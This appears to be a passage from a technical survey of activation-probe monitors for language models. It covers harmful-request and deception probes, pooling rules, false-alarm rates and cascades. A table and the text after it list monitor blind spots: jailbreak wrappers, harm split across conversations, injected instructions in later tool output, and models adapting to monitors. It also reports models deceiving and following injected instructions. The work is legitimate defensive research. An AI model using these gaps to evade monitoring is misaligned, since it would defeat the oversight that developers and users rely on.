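The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the original. The probe's lower rate of weaknesses is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, so it could easily be due to chance. Anthropic measured the refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that recorded the system's decisions without acting on them.

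The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes. Combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, even though one of those classifiers took more compute to run than the probe. This suggests that the probe got some information from the hidden states that the text classifiers didn't use.

### Requiring several windows to agree

A window of 16 tokens can still react to a few technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, an April paper written partly at Anthropic, found that probes often flagged harmless discussions of biology for this reason. They changed the training rule so that the score for a conversation is the average over its K highest windows:

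score = (1/K) · Σ z(t), over the K windows with the highest z(t)

With K = 8, one high-scoring window is no longer enough. If one window scores +5 and the next seven score −1, the average is −0.25. The researchers also added a penalty for uneven scores, but only for harmless conversations. Harmful conversations can have one suspicious passage at the start and another much later, and applying the penalty to them too made detection worse in most tests.

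He and colleagues report that the share of harmful conversations detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The gains were smaller on a second set of tests, about chemical weapons. A version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates rose from 78.9 to 81.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5 to 76.2 in Qwen3-8B. The Llama result varied by about 2.6 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. On shorter conversations about general high-stakes topics, the method improved on Anthropic's rule by about one point or less.

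The rule is also less strict than it sounds because neighbouring windows overlap. Eight of them can cover just 23 tokens, nine of which appear in all eight windows, so a cluster of technical terms could raise all eight scores together. He et al. acknowledge that long professional discussions still cause false alarms because such terms appear throughout.

One of their experiments shows why hidden states can be more useful than the text. They encoded harmful requests in simple ciphers. When the model couldn't read a cipher, the probe's AUROC was about 0.6, close to chance. After they taught the model the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, reached up to 0.99. The probe was evidently detecting the meaning the model had decoded, even though the text still looked like nonsense.

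### Deception probes

To detect deception, researchers have usually monitored the model's response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced the best-known design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (ICML 2025). Bajwa and Poesio repeated this design with a smaller model.

The training data consist of pairs of conversations. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) tells the assistant to be honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact, and the assistant responds with the same true statement missing its last five words, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The sentence could therefore still become either true or false.

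The probe scores each remaining word of the response and averages the scores, using 7 of the 56 tokens in this example. It skips the user's turn, the template tokens, and the system prompt, which contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would make the task trivial. The responses in each pair are identical, so only the system prompt can make their hidden states differ.

Probes did much worse on the smaller model in a test where a role-play character has a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, while Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached 0.706 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached 0.992 on another test, but the honest and deceptive examples in that test again shared the same response and differed only in the system prompt. The probe may have recognized a situation that calls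 for deception without recognizing the lie itself. The role-play test is better evidence about lying because the situation is the same and only the answers differ.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested similar probes on a more natural kind of falsehood. Chinese Qwen3 models sometimes give false answers about politically sensitive events even though they have learned the facts. The probes could often detect these answers, but asking the same model whether the response was accurate worked about as well in one model and better in the other. The researchers also chose the probe's training instructions from ten versions based on performance on the test datasets, so the probe's results somewhat overstate its performance.

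A probe may still improve a text monitor. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim gave a monitor the probe's score for each token along with the text. They describe the improvement over a text-only monitor as "weak but encouraging".

### Cost and false alarms

Running a probe takes little computation, although reading more positions adds to it and may raise more false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Most pooling rules also need little memory. A mean needs only a running total, and Kramár and colleagues give a method for updating an attention-weighted mean with little computation as each token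 arrives. Training on long texts takes more resources, as Google found.

False alarms are a more serious concern. If a monitor makes n independent checks and each has a probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% alarm rate per check becomes 40.1% after ten checks and 64.2% after twenty if the checks are independent. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the increase is smaller for checks within one text, but it doesn't disappear.

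In Google's tests, the false-alarm rate on long prompts depended heavily on the pooling rule. With all thresholds set on short prompts, MultiMax flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts and 7.8% of long ones, while the rolling probe's rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. Taking a maximum can cause even more false alarms when the probe was trained at another position, as when Doda's final-token probe flagged every harmless prompt in its test. A monitor can read more positions without many more false alarms if the pooling rule requires neighbouring tokens to agree and the probe was trained on all the positions it reads.

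Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high if the monitor blocks users directly. At that rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. If a monitor for harmful requests performed as well as this probe, and 100 of every million requests were harmful, it would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A cascade makes such a probe usable by having a second classifier check what the probe flags. Anthropic's probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, but the whole system refused only 0.05%, so more than 99% of the conversations the probe flagged went ahead.

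The cascade still depends on the probe, because the second classifier never examines a conversation that the probe lets through. The threshold also has to suit the way people use the system. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that had read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and let the agent try each task ten times. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 10% of tasks, produced them on 19% to 20%.

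Operators need a lot of harmless data to set a monitor's threshold reliably. Gao shows that setting a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent examples. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299 tasks.

### Positions that monitors skip

Even monitors that combine many positions leave some out. In the table, a gap is "demonstrated" if an experiment has shown a monitor missing something because it left out a position, and "inferred" if the gap follows from the monitor's design or from other kinds of experiments.

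| Monitor | Positions read | Positions skipped | What it could miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSwitch's request probe | final prompt token | the rest of the prompt, the response | harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers | misses demonstrated, positional cause inferred |
| Google's input probes | the prompt | reasoning, response | harm that becomes clear only in the response | demonstrated for text classifiers, inferred for probes |
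| Anthropic's 2026 probe | prompt and response | other conversations | a harmful task divided among conversations | inferred |
| Deception probes | words of the response | system prompt, user's turn, template | a sign of deception present only before the response | inferred |
| Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probe | words of all speakers | template tokens | information gathered at the template | inferred |
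| Gao's agent monitor | input up to the first request after a tool result | later reasoning and tool output | a malicious instruction that arrives later | inferred |
| Probe at a single filler token | one position | the rest of the filler | information spread over the filler | demonstrated |
| Text monitor | visible words | all hidden states | intermediate results that the model doesn't write down | demonstrated |

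Skipping a position can be reasonable. Bajwa and Poesio left out the template tokens because they made up 53% of their training examples and diluted the mean. But the header probes showed that an assistant header can hold a clear sign of harm, so a monitor could use a separate probe for the template instead of discarding it. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, likewise add little to a mean over ordinary words, but Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate results from their positions.

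Tool output is probably the most important gap in monitoring agents, which may read far more text from websites and files than from their users. A probe can read this text, but one trained on users' requests may misclassify it. Models may also adapt to a monitor, so one that covers every position today could miss more later.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, describe a monitor that doesn't require choosing positions in advance. They add a question after the conversation, such as whether an instruction in a tool result changed the model's decision. They then train a small set of extra weights, active only from the question onward, so that the model answers it. While answering, the model can attend to the entire KV cache, including the tool output and the template tokens. In a test of whether a user's hint had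 changed the model's answer, these monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on hidden states from a second run, in which the model read the same conversation in a different format. These monitors did almost as well as those trained on the original run. Across all the tests, access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. An operator could therefore save only the text of a suspicious conversation and compute hidden states for every position later. The original run helped more for conversations in which rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour, so a rerun may be least reliable when the model's decision was close.
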